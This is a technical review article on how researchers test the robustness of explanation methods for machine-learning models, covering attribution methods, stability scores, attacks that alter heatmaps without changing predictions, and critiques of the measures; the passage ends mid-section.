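# Robustness tests for explanations of AI models: from similar inputs to similar outputs

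## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

A method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions is robust to the degree that its explanations change little when the input changes slightly. Researchers took up the subject in the late 2010s, after finding that standard methods gave very different explanations for some pairs of images that people could not tell apart and that a model put in the same class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Much of the later work concerns an added condition, that the model's outputs should also be similar before anyone compares the explanations.

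### How attribution methods score an input

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each input, it computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Two inputs can share a predicted class even though their logits differ widely. With two classes, logits of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 98 percent, while logits of 2 and 1.9 give it about 52 percent.

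An attribution method gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the prediction. When the input is an image, developers usually display the scores as a heatmap.

Gradient saliency scores each feature by the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to that feature, which measures how fast the logit would move if the feature changed a little. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply coefficients by feature values to debug a prediction (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). With gradient times input, a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so if zero stands for black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues,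 2017, *SmoothGrad*).

Both methods break down where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, and gradient saliency gives x no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ such as a black image, follows the straight line from there to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

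IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

SmoothGrad, a method by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to copies of the input, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. On their image classifier, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

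The other common methods query the model on altered inputs and need no derivatives. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the class score falls. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples inputs near the one in question, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on them, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory and treats the features as players who jointly produce the output. A feature's score is the amount by which the output changes when that feature joins a group of the others, averaged over all possible groups.

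### Faithful, plausible, robust

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge consults a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome. They also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it.

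Usefulness is not a reliable guide either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking heatmaps accompany the correct answers, but the heatmaps have nothing to do with how the model decides. In practice, evaluation has often been even less rigorous. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, surveyed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence for it. Robustness tests are part of the response because a computer can run them without asking anyone whether the heatmap looks right.

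Explanation robustness also differs from model robustness, which is how little the model's prediction changes under small changes to the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) illustrates the difference with a medical example. Suppose a classifier correctly labels two visually indistinguishable pathology images as malignant, but the heatmap marks a different patch of tissue in each. The explanation has changed even though the prediction has not, and this could mislead a doctor who uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy.

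Researchers use different terms for the robustness of explanations. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls it "attributional robustness" and also uses "sensitivity", with low sensitivity meaning high robustness. Other papers call it "stability", or call its absence "fragility". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the evaluation metrics of 362 publications, uses "continuity" to reduce confusion with model robustness. It reserves "consistency" for whether a method returns the same explanation when run twice on the same input. LIME's explanations can differ between runs because it samples randomly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the resulting uncertainty.

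The term "sensitivity" needs the most care. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a property that explanations should have. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and receive different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. Smilkov and colleagues call every gradient heatmap a "sensitivity map", whether or not it is robust.

### The five choices in a robustness test

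Every test finds inputs similar to a given one and compares their explanations with the original input's. To score robustness this way, a researcher has to make five choices.

Robustness tests differ in which inputs they count as near. Most fix a radius and measure distance with a norm, and the choice of norm affects which inputs fall within the radius. In an image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 and changing a single pixel by 1 both move the image a Euclidean distance of 1. Under the maximum norm, which records only the largest change to any pixel, the distances are 0.01 and 1. Tests also differ in where the nearby inputs come from. Ghorbani and colleagues create them by perturbing the original image, whereas Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use real examples from a dataset that lie within the radius.

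A test can leave the model's output unconstrained, or accept only neighbours with the same predicted class, as Ghorbani and colleagues do. The same-class rule is loose on its own, since the inputs above with probabilities of 98 and 52 percent would satisfy it. Kiourti and colleagues also require the logit of the predicted class to stay within a set margin.

Comparing two explanations calls for a measure of its own, and three are common. Euclidean distance applies to the scores directly. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the two explanations have in common. Rank correlation (Spearman's and Kendall's are the usual versions) compares the complete orderings and equals 1 when they agree. These measures can contradict one another. Suppose an explanation gives four features the scores 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and consider two ways in which it might change:

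| Change to the explanation | Euclidean distance | Top-2 overlap | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two scores trade places | 0.28 | 100% | 0.8 |
| All four scores double | 0.60 | 100% | 1.0 |

Doubling every score in an explanation can be a large change when measured by distance, but it leaves the ranking of features the same. Ghorbani and colleagues remove such differences of scale by dividing each explanation's scores by their sum before comparing explanations. Top-k overlap has the opposite weakness, since a trivial change in scores can move features with nearly equal scores in or out of the top k.

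A test must also reduce many comparisons to one figure. Bhatt and colleagues define two ways to do this. Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between the original explanation and any neighbour's, and average sensitivity is the mean distance, weighted by how likely each neighbour is. If 99 of 100 equally likely neighbours have explanations at a distance of 0.1 and the other's is at a distance of 5, the maximum is 5 and the average is about 0.15. The maximum matters to someone who fears manipulation, while a user who meets only ordinary inputs may care more about the average. Some tests also divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the largest such ratio found near a given input.

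The last part of a robustness test is the search for small input changes that alter the explanation. Adding random noise takes little compute but can miss the worst cases. Ghorbani and colleagues use it only as a baseline. Their main procedure changes the image step by step in whichever direction alters the explanation most, and discards results that change the predicted class. Any search of this kind gives a lower bound on fragility, because a failure to find a large change in the explanation may mean only that the search was weak.

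### A model simple enough to check by hand

If a model has two features, a and b, and its output is f = 3a + b, its gradient is (3, 1) at every input. Gradient saliency therefore gives the same explanation everywhere, so it is perfectly robust under any combination of the five choices.

Gradient times input behaves differently on the same model. Its explanation is (3a, b), the amount that each feature adds to the output. At a = 1 and b = 2.9, the scores are 3 and 2.9, so a ranks first. If b rises to 3.1, the scores become 3 and 3.1, and b ranks first. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is only 0.2, the same as the change in the input, but their top-1 overlap is zero. Whether gradient times input counts as robust here therefore depends on the measure. Both methods are correct about this model, but the gradient measures how steeply the output responds to each feature, while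 gradient times input measures how much of the output each feature supplies.

### No true explanation to compare with

Anyone can check an explanation of 3a + b against the formula, but nobody knows the true explanation of a deep network's output, so its explanations can't be checked this way. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts of altering the data. For example, if a tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels and the class score drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training set.

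Looking at the heatmap does not help either. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation, and find that a viewer who judges the heatmap by how it looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

Even full knowledge of the function may not settle which explanation is correct. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the features are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit for the output of 1, because that feature limits the output. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

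Robustness is an indirect test of whether an explanation is correct. It compares two explanations that there is reason to expect will agree, so it doesn't require knowing the true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give one such reason, the prediction assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this assumption holds and a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs, an explanation that changes between them must be wrong about at least one.

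But the model itself may behave differently at the two inputs. For example, instead of the linear model, we could use one that outputs the larger of 3a + b and a + 3b. At a = 1.01 and b = 1, the output is 4.03 and the gradient is (3, 1). At a = 1 and b = 1.01, the output is also 4.03, but the gradient is (1, 3). The inputs are almost identical and the outputs are equal, yet the explanation reverses which input matters more, and it is correct both times.

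Networks built from ReLU units have many such creases. Smilkov and colleagues varied an image along a line so short that its two ends looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. They allow that noisy heatmaps may be faithful, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random may really be central to the decision. However, they favour the view that the variation is local and essentially meaningless. The derivatives are the same under both interpretations, which differ on whether a derivative at one point is a good measure of importance.

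## What did the first tests require, and what did they find?

By 2018 researchers had seen heatmaps change between nearly identical images, but they couldn't tell from a few striking examples which methods were worse, or by how much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a score that works for any attribution method and gave two arguments for why a good method should do well on it.

They argue that an explanation valid around a point has to stay roughly constant near it, because an explanation of one input that fails for an almost identical one gives users a false sense of understanding the model. They also point out that people may want to predict with an explanation. A simple approximation could stand in for a complicated model near the input, provided that it still holds there.

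An unstable explanation can still predict well over short distances, which weakens the argument from prediction. For example, the model that outputs the larger of 3a + b and a + 3b has a gradient of (3, 1) at a = 1.01 and b = 1. Someone who assumed that 3a + b still held at a = 1 and b = 1.01 would predict 4.01. The true output is 4.03, so the prediction is off by only half a percent, even though the gradient has changed to (1, 3).

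### A limit on how fast explanations may change

The score rests on an idea from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L exists such that the function's value never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reject the global form of this condition, since nobody expects very distant inputs to share an explanation. Their local form, with E(x) for the vector of scores that an attribution method gives to input x, requires that for every input x₀ there be a radius δ > 0 and a constant L such that

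‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x₀‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

Both δ and L may differ from one input to the next. Nobody knows L in advance, so they estimate it by searching near each input for the largest ratio:

L̂(xᵢ) = max ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖₂ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, over all xⱼ within ε of xᵢ

The paper prints "argmax", which would return the neighbour xⱼ, but it reports the ratio. For the model 3a + b, the estimate for gradient saliency is 0 everywhere. The estimate for gradient times input is 3, because raising a by 0.1 raises a's score by 0.3.

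Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't specify an ideal value for the estimate and use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, because the estimate grows with the scale of the scores, as any distance between explanations does.

The largest ratio is hard to find because many attribution methods are not differentiable from end to end, so a search can't follow a gradient, and each evaluation takes a lot of computation. The search therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios already computed and uses it to choose the next neighbour to try. It was limited to 200 calls per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they take longer. The radius ε was 0.1, and for convenience the neighbours came from a box around the input instead of a ball. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so 200 tries cover very little of the box, and the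 true maximum may be much higher than the estimate.

Small continuous changes make no sense for some data. A person's record may contain only categories, and no record lies a hundredth of the way from one category to another. For such cases the paper defines a weaker version that compares an input only with real examples from a finite sample X:

L̃(xᵢ) = max ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖₂ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, over all xⱼ in X within ε of xᵢ

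This is trivial to compute, but an input with no close neighbour in the sample gets no score at all.

In their text, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe input changes too slight to alter the prediction much, but both of their formulas restrict only the distance between inputs, so a neighbour counts even if the model puts it in a different class. Two later papers also place no condition on the model's output. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the local ratio, correctly written with "max". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Lipschitz stability among the axioms for attribution methods, in the global form that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had rejected. Other researchers added output conditions in several forms.

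### Tables, digits and a dog

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with an artificial dataset with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a two-layer neural network, the explanations differed considerably between some neighbouring points, and LIME's explanations often differed from SHAP's.

The next test used standard data tables from the public UCI repository. For each table, the test trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and computed the estimate for LIME and SHAP at a random sample of test points (200 according to the text, 100 according to the figure). In the Boston housing data, the search found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. The test did not require neighbours to have similar outputs, and a random forest's output moves in jumps as an input crosses the thresholds in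 its trees. Some of the instability may therefore come from neighbours that the forest treated differently.

COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending, has categorical features, so they used the finite-sample version with about 600 test examples. The model was a logistic regression, and they displayed the pair of defendants with the largest ratio. Logistic regression applies the same coefficients to every person, so a change in how the model weights features can't account for the difference between the pair's explanations. SHAP scores may still differ for a good reason, since they depend on each person's feature values.

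For images they compared seven methods: LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. They made three copies of an MNIST digit, added random noise to each, and explained the predictions. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those of LIME and occlusion varied dramatically. They also searched for the worst neighbours of 100 test digits and again found every method unstable, LIME especially.

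The last experiment used a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. At this size the search took too much computation to repeat over a whole dataset, so the experiment covered only a few images. For one of them, a photograph of a dog, the search found an altered version that looks almost the same to a person but has a very different saliency map. The network labelled both versions "bull mastiff", with a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, so a changed prediction can't account for the difference between the maps. With so few images, the experiment can't show how common such cases are.

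Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most of the popular methods were not robust, and that methods which only query the model were less stable than those that use gradients. LIME and SHAP had a smaller search budget, which makes this ranking more convincing, since a shorter search tends to find smaller ratios. But LIME's random sampling makes the ranking less convincing, because it can produce a large ratio even if the model behaves identically at both inputs. For example, if two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.05, the same random difference between inputs 0.001 apart gives a ratio of about 50. The score mixes this noise with any real response to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether explanations of an unstable model should be expected to be stable, and gave no single answer.

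### Building stability into the model

One remedy was to train models whose explanations are stable from the start. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed models of the form

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly the input shows some concept, such as a diagonal stroke in a digit, and θᵢ(x) is the weight the model gives to that concept. The explanation lists these concepts and weights, which the model combines in a sum to produce its output. An ordinary linear model has fixed weights, but here a neural network computes them for each input, so without some constraint they could change sharply between similar inputs.

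The restraint is a penalty during training. By the product rule, the gradient of f has two parts, one from changes in the concepts and one from changes in the weights:

∇f = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ

The penalty is the size of ∇f − Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ, the part of ∇f that comes from the weights θᵢ changing with the input. When it is near zero, the model behaves around each input like a linear model with fixed weights. A factor λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

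On MNIST, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11 percent without it to 98.7 percent at its strongest setting. On two tabular datasets, the penalty often improved accuracy, although accuracy eventually fell as stability increased. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that the self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods they compared. For these networks, however, they divided the change in the weights θ by the change in the concepts h. A small change to the image that greatly altered the concepts would therefore lower the ratio and make the explanation look more stable.

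Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this gap in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered a handwritten 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, while the weights hardly changed and the network still classified it as a 9. They also attacked a network that compares each input with a set of learned example digits and combines the distances with fixed weights. The stability score covers only the weights, not the distances, so this network has a perfect score of zero at every input. Even so, they altered a 2 so that the closest example was a 0, though the network still labelled it as a 2.

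### Attacks that leave the label alone

Ghorbani and colleagues, who released their paper in 2017 and published it in 2019, did put a condition on the output. They posed the search for a misleading neighbour as an optimisation problem. With I(x) for the heatmap of image x, δ for the change to the image and D for a measure of how far the heatmap has changed, the problem is:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))
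subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

The maximum norm in the first constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. All their attacks on heatmaps follow one procedure:

1. Start from the original image and compute, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase D.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases D.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value.
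4. Repeat this 300 times, then choose the image with the largest D among those that kept the original label.

The label condition applies only in the last step, where it is used to filter the finished images. The first step needs a workaround for gradient saliency, because finding out how the heatmap responds to a pixel means differentiating the network twice, and the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The search therefore ran on a copy of the network with softplus units, which approximate ReLU but have a rounded corner. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

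The three attacks change the heatmap in different ways. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, on the reasoning that this centre often draws a viewer's eye. The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region of the image that the attacker chooses. One targeted attack on a photograph of a trailer truck moved the heatmap's focus to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

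The top-k and mass-centre attacks were tested on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. The attribution methods were gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The attacks changed none of the network's labels and did not significantly change its confidence.

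The baseline was random noise that moved each pixel up or down by ε. With ε at 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for all three methods. The two deliberate attacks were far more effective than noise and about equal to each other on top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation. The mass-centre attack changed the heatmaps' appearance most. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, and the smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to attack than those of ImageNet.

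A further experiment targeted influence functions, a different kind of explanation that identifies the training examples that most affected a prediction. On a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, a one-step attack with ε = 8 left, on average, only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the heatmaps before and after the attack to the network, not to a fault in the attribution methods. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one particular input, and after the attack it correctly measures that sensitivity at the altered input.

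### Curvature

The gradient of a model changes from place to place because the model curves. For a small shift δ, Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. In a strongly curved model, even a tiny δ can produce a large change.

The model f = a + 50b² illustrates this. Its gradient is (1, 100b), and the only nonzero entry in its Hessian is the second derivative with respect to b, which is 100. The table shows how the model changes between a = 1, b = 0 and three nearby points, and includes integrated gradients scores with a baseline of zero for comparison.

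| Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1.02, 0) | 1.02 | (1, 0) | (1.02, 0) |
| (1, 0.02) | 1.02 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.02) |
| (0.98, 0.02) | 1 | (1, 2) | (0.98, 0.02) |

Raising a by 0.02 and raising b by 0.02 have the same effect on the output. Raising a does not change the gradient, because the model does not curve in that direction, but raising b changes it from (1, 0) to (1, 2), so b replaces a as the top feature. The gradient changes by 100 times as much as the input, so the local Lipschitz estimate is 100. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that in general, to a first approximation, the gradient changes by at most the length of the input shift times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Here that limit is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which the shift in b reaches.

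Both gradients are correct. Integrated gradients hardly change when b shifts, because b contributes only 0.02 of the output of 1.02. In this model at least, that fits the finding that integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Images add the problem of high dimension. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model that takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through one curved function. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the sum moves by 1, a hundred times as far, although no pixel changes by more than before. An attacker can choose the signs, so the advantage of a deliberate attack over random noise grows with the number of pixels.

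This one-function model can't account for the attacks by itself, however. A shift in the sum multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, and Ghorbani and colleagues divide each heatmap by its total, which cancels the factor out. An attack can reorder the features only if the model curves more in some directions than in others, as a + 50b² does. In the one-function model, the direction that changes the scores most also changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the two directions can be perpendicular in deeper networks, which makes it possible to change the heatmap without changing the label.

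The last row of the table shows how far this can go. At a = 0.98 and b = 0.02 the output is exactly 1, as it was at the start, and the top feature has still switched. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did the same with real networks. They chose a target heatmap in advance and adjusted the image to minimise

‖E(x′) − target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

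where x′ is the altered image and g(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second holds the outputs in place, which is much stricter than keeping the label. They ran the procedure on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, with a network called VGG-16. A picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat, and another image received a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The labels never changed, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

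Their account of why this works starts from the surface of all inputs that share one output value. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit for gradients scaled to length 1 in networks with softplus units:

‖E(p) − E(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

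Here λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface near the two points, and d is the distance between them along the surface. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, which is one way two nearly identical images can get very different heatmaps. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Between the first and last rows of the table, the curvature is at most 100 and the distance along the curve is about 0.03, so the limit is about 3. Two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, and the actual difference here is about 1.05.

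In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces and bends only at the creases where they meet. In softplus units, β controls how sharply they bend, and the limit on the change in the explanation is proportional to β. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed explanations on a copy of the network with softplus units and β near 1, leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. The manipulated heatmaps became close to the originals again. Attacks designed to target the smoothed method directly were much less successful.

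SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect but required more computation. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise equals the plain gradient of a blurred copy of the model. In their attacks on up to 1,000 images per dataset, SmoothGrad was more robust than gradient saliency and integrated gradients on most measures. They also found that an alteration designed to disturb gradient saliency often disturbed integrated gradients too, and disturbed SmoothGrad less.

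### Does top-k overlap exaggerate?

Many of the early results depended on top-k overlap, and random noise was suspiciously effective at reducing it. Ghorbani and colleagues had noticed that noise could cut the overlap to less than 30 percent while leaving the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argued that the measure is at fault. If every high-scoring pixel in a scattered pattern moves one place to the right, the heatmap looks the same to a person, but the overlap can fall to zero.

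They measured how noise affects the integrated gradients of ordinary image classifiers. They added either different random noise to each image or the same random pattern to all of them. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives the overlap after the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues for two of the same datasets, MNIST and a set of flower photographs. The attack figure for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, comes from Kamath and colleagues.

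| Dataset | Top-k overlap, separate noise | Top-k overlap, one shared pattern | Top-k overlap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75% | 59% | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54% | 53% | about 40% |
| Flower | 82% | 93% | 8% |

On the digits and the clothes, a fixed random pattern that doesn't depend on the image or the network is nearly as effective as a purpose-built attack. The objection is much weaker for the flowers, where noise leaves most of the top pixels in place and the attack removes nearly all of them. The early tests may have exaggerated how fragile explanations are under ordinary noise, but noise that resembles an attack can't explain the flower result.

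Kamath and colleagues proposed counting a top pixel as preserved if it is near a top pixel of the other heatmap. With a tolerance of one pixel, the measured overlap after the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rose from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent. On ImageNet, with random noise, gradient saliency and a tolerance of three pixels, it rose from 38 to 79 percent.

The looser measure, however, can give unrelated heatmaps a high score. A tolerance of three pixels means a window of 7 by 7, or 49 pixels, around each top pixel. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over an image of 227 by 227 pixels, their windows would cover about 61 percent of it, so an unrelated heatmap would score about 61 percent by chance. The corresponding figure for plain overlap is 2 percent. Top pixels often cluster, which makes the windows overlap and lowers the chance level, but a score of 79 percent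 is still weaker evidence that two heatmaps agree than it seems.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of heatmaps for flower images, one from the original and one from an altered copy. About 70 percent of the answers agreed with the looser measure and 30 percent with plain overlap. The 70 percent includes both answers that the two heatmaps were the same and answers that preferred the altered image's heatmap. The survey measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

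They redesigned the attack to target the looser measure, but it became weaker, even when scored by that measure. They concluded that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a stronger attack, high scores on the looser measure may be partly due to a poor search. Kiourti and colleagues later repeated the complaint that existing measures react to random changes in the input, but they responded by comparing only inputs with similar logits. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) replaces the attacker with small Gaussian noise and scores a method by how little its explanations drift.

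## Can two inputs look alike to a person and differ for the model?

The early tests rest on the similar-input principle, which requires similar explanations for inputs that look alike to a person or are close under a norm such as Euclidean distance. The main objection is that neither kind of similarity shows that the model processes the inputs in the same way. If it processes them differently, a faithful explanation has to differ too, and the test will count that difference against the attribution method.

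Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a model can treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. They point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people can't detect the change, though a model puts them in a different class with high confidence.

A change that seems large to a person can also make little difference to a model's output. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions, and it answered 65.7 percent correctly. When they replaced the questions with blanks, leaving only the passages and options, the classifier kept its original answer 64 percent of the time. In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

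### A tree that branches at 3

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) make the objection in *EXSUM* with a decision tree, a model that tests one feature after another and chooses a branch based on each result. Their tree first compares the second feature with a threshold of 3. Two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it is likely to use different features, so a correct explanation should be different for each input.

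To see what this does to a robustness score, suppose that the features are a, b and c, and that the branches work as follows:

- If b is below 3, the output is 0.9 when a is above 5, and 0.2 otherwise.
- If b is 3 or more, the output is 0.6 when c is above 5, and 0.1 otherwise.

The table shows the scores from occlusion when it replaces each feature in turn with zero.

| Input (a, b, c) | Output | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
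|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2.99, 8) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 3.01, 8) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Below the threshold, only a matters. Above it, the tree ignores a and uses c, and b gets a negative score because setting it to zero moves the input to the other branch, where the output is higher. Both explanations are correct, but they are about 0.91 apart while the inputs are only 0.02 apart, a ratio of about 46. With inputs at 2.999 and 3.001 the ratio is over 450, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach the threshold. Gradient saliency would get a perfect score on the same test, because the tree's output is flat on either side of 3, so every derivative is zero and the explanation never changes. But that explanation gives no information about which features the tree uses.

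*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) concludes that a faithful method should reflect a discontinuity in the model, and that scores need to be robust only where the model is. In this example the outputs also differ, so a test that accepted only neighbours with similar outputs would exclude the pair. But a tree could also reach the same output by different branches, and the test would not exclude a pair like that.

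### How often does slight noise change the prediction?

Neural networks' outputs usually change more gradually than those of decision trees, but Kiourti and colleagues found that an image classifier's predictions can also change under very little noise. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to copies of an image, the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent. With normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. Such a steep rise in errors suggests that the original image lay close to a boundary between classes, and other images may be much less sensitive.

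Kiourti and colleagues use the result to question three assumptions in earlier tests: that a model treats inputs as similar whenever they are numerically or visually close, that the training data show which inputs count as neighbours of a new one, and that the model's output is stable under small changes.

The noise test counts only against robustness tests that set no condition on the model's output. It therefore applies to the formulas of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but not to the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which require the predicted class to stay the same. Kiourti and colleagues themselves include this requirement when they define the sensitivity measure of Bhatt and colleagues.

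Changed labels may not account for much of the instability. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports a flip rate for explanations of language models across 64,800 cases, with lower rates meaning more stability. Excluding cases where the predicted label changed lowered the rate from 0.475 to 0.471 for BERT and from 0.147 to 0.125 for Qwen 7B, a larger model. The paper concludes that the remaining instability comes from the attributions, but this goes too far, because a model may process an input differently and still give it the same label.

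### One score with two causes

An explanation E(x) = M(f, x) depends on both the model f and the attribution method M. The local Lipschitz estimate measures how fast the explanation changes as the input x changes, so a high value can come from either the model or the method.

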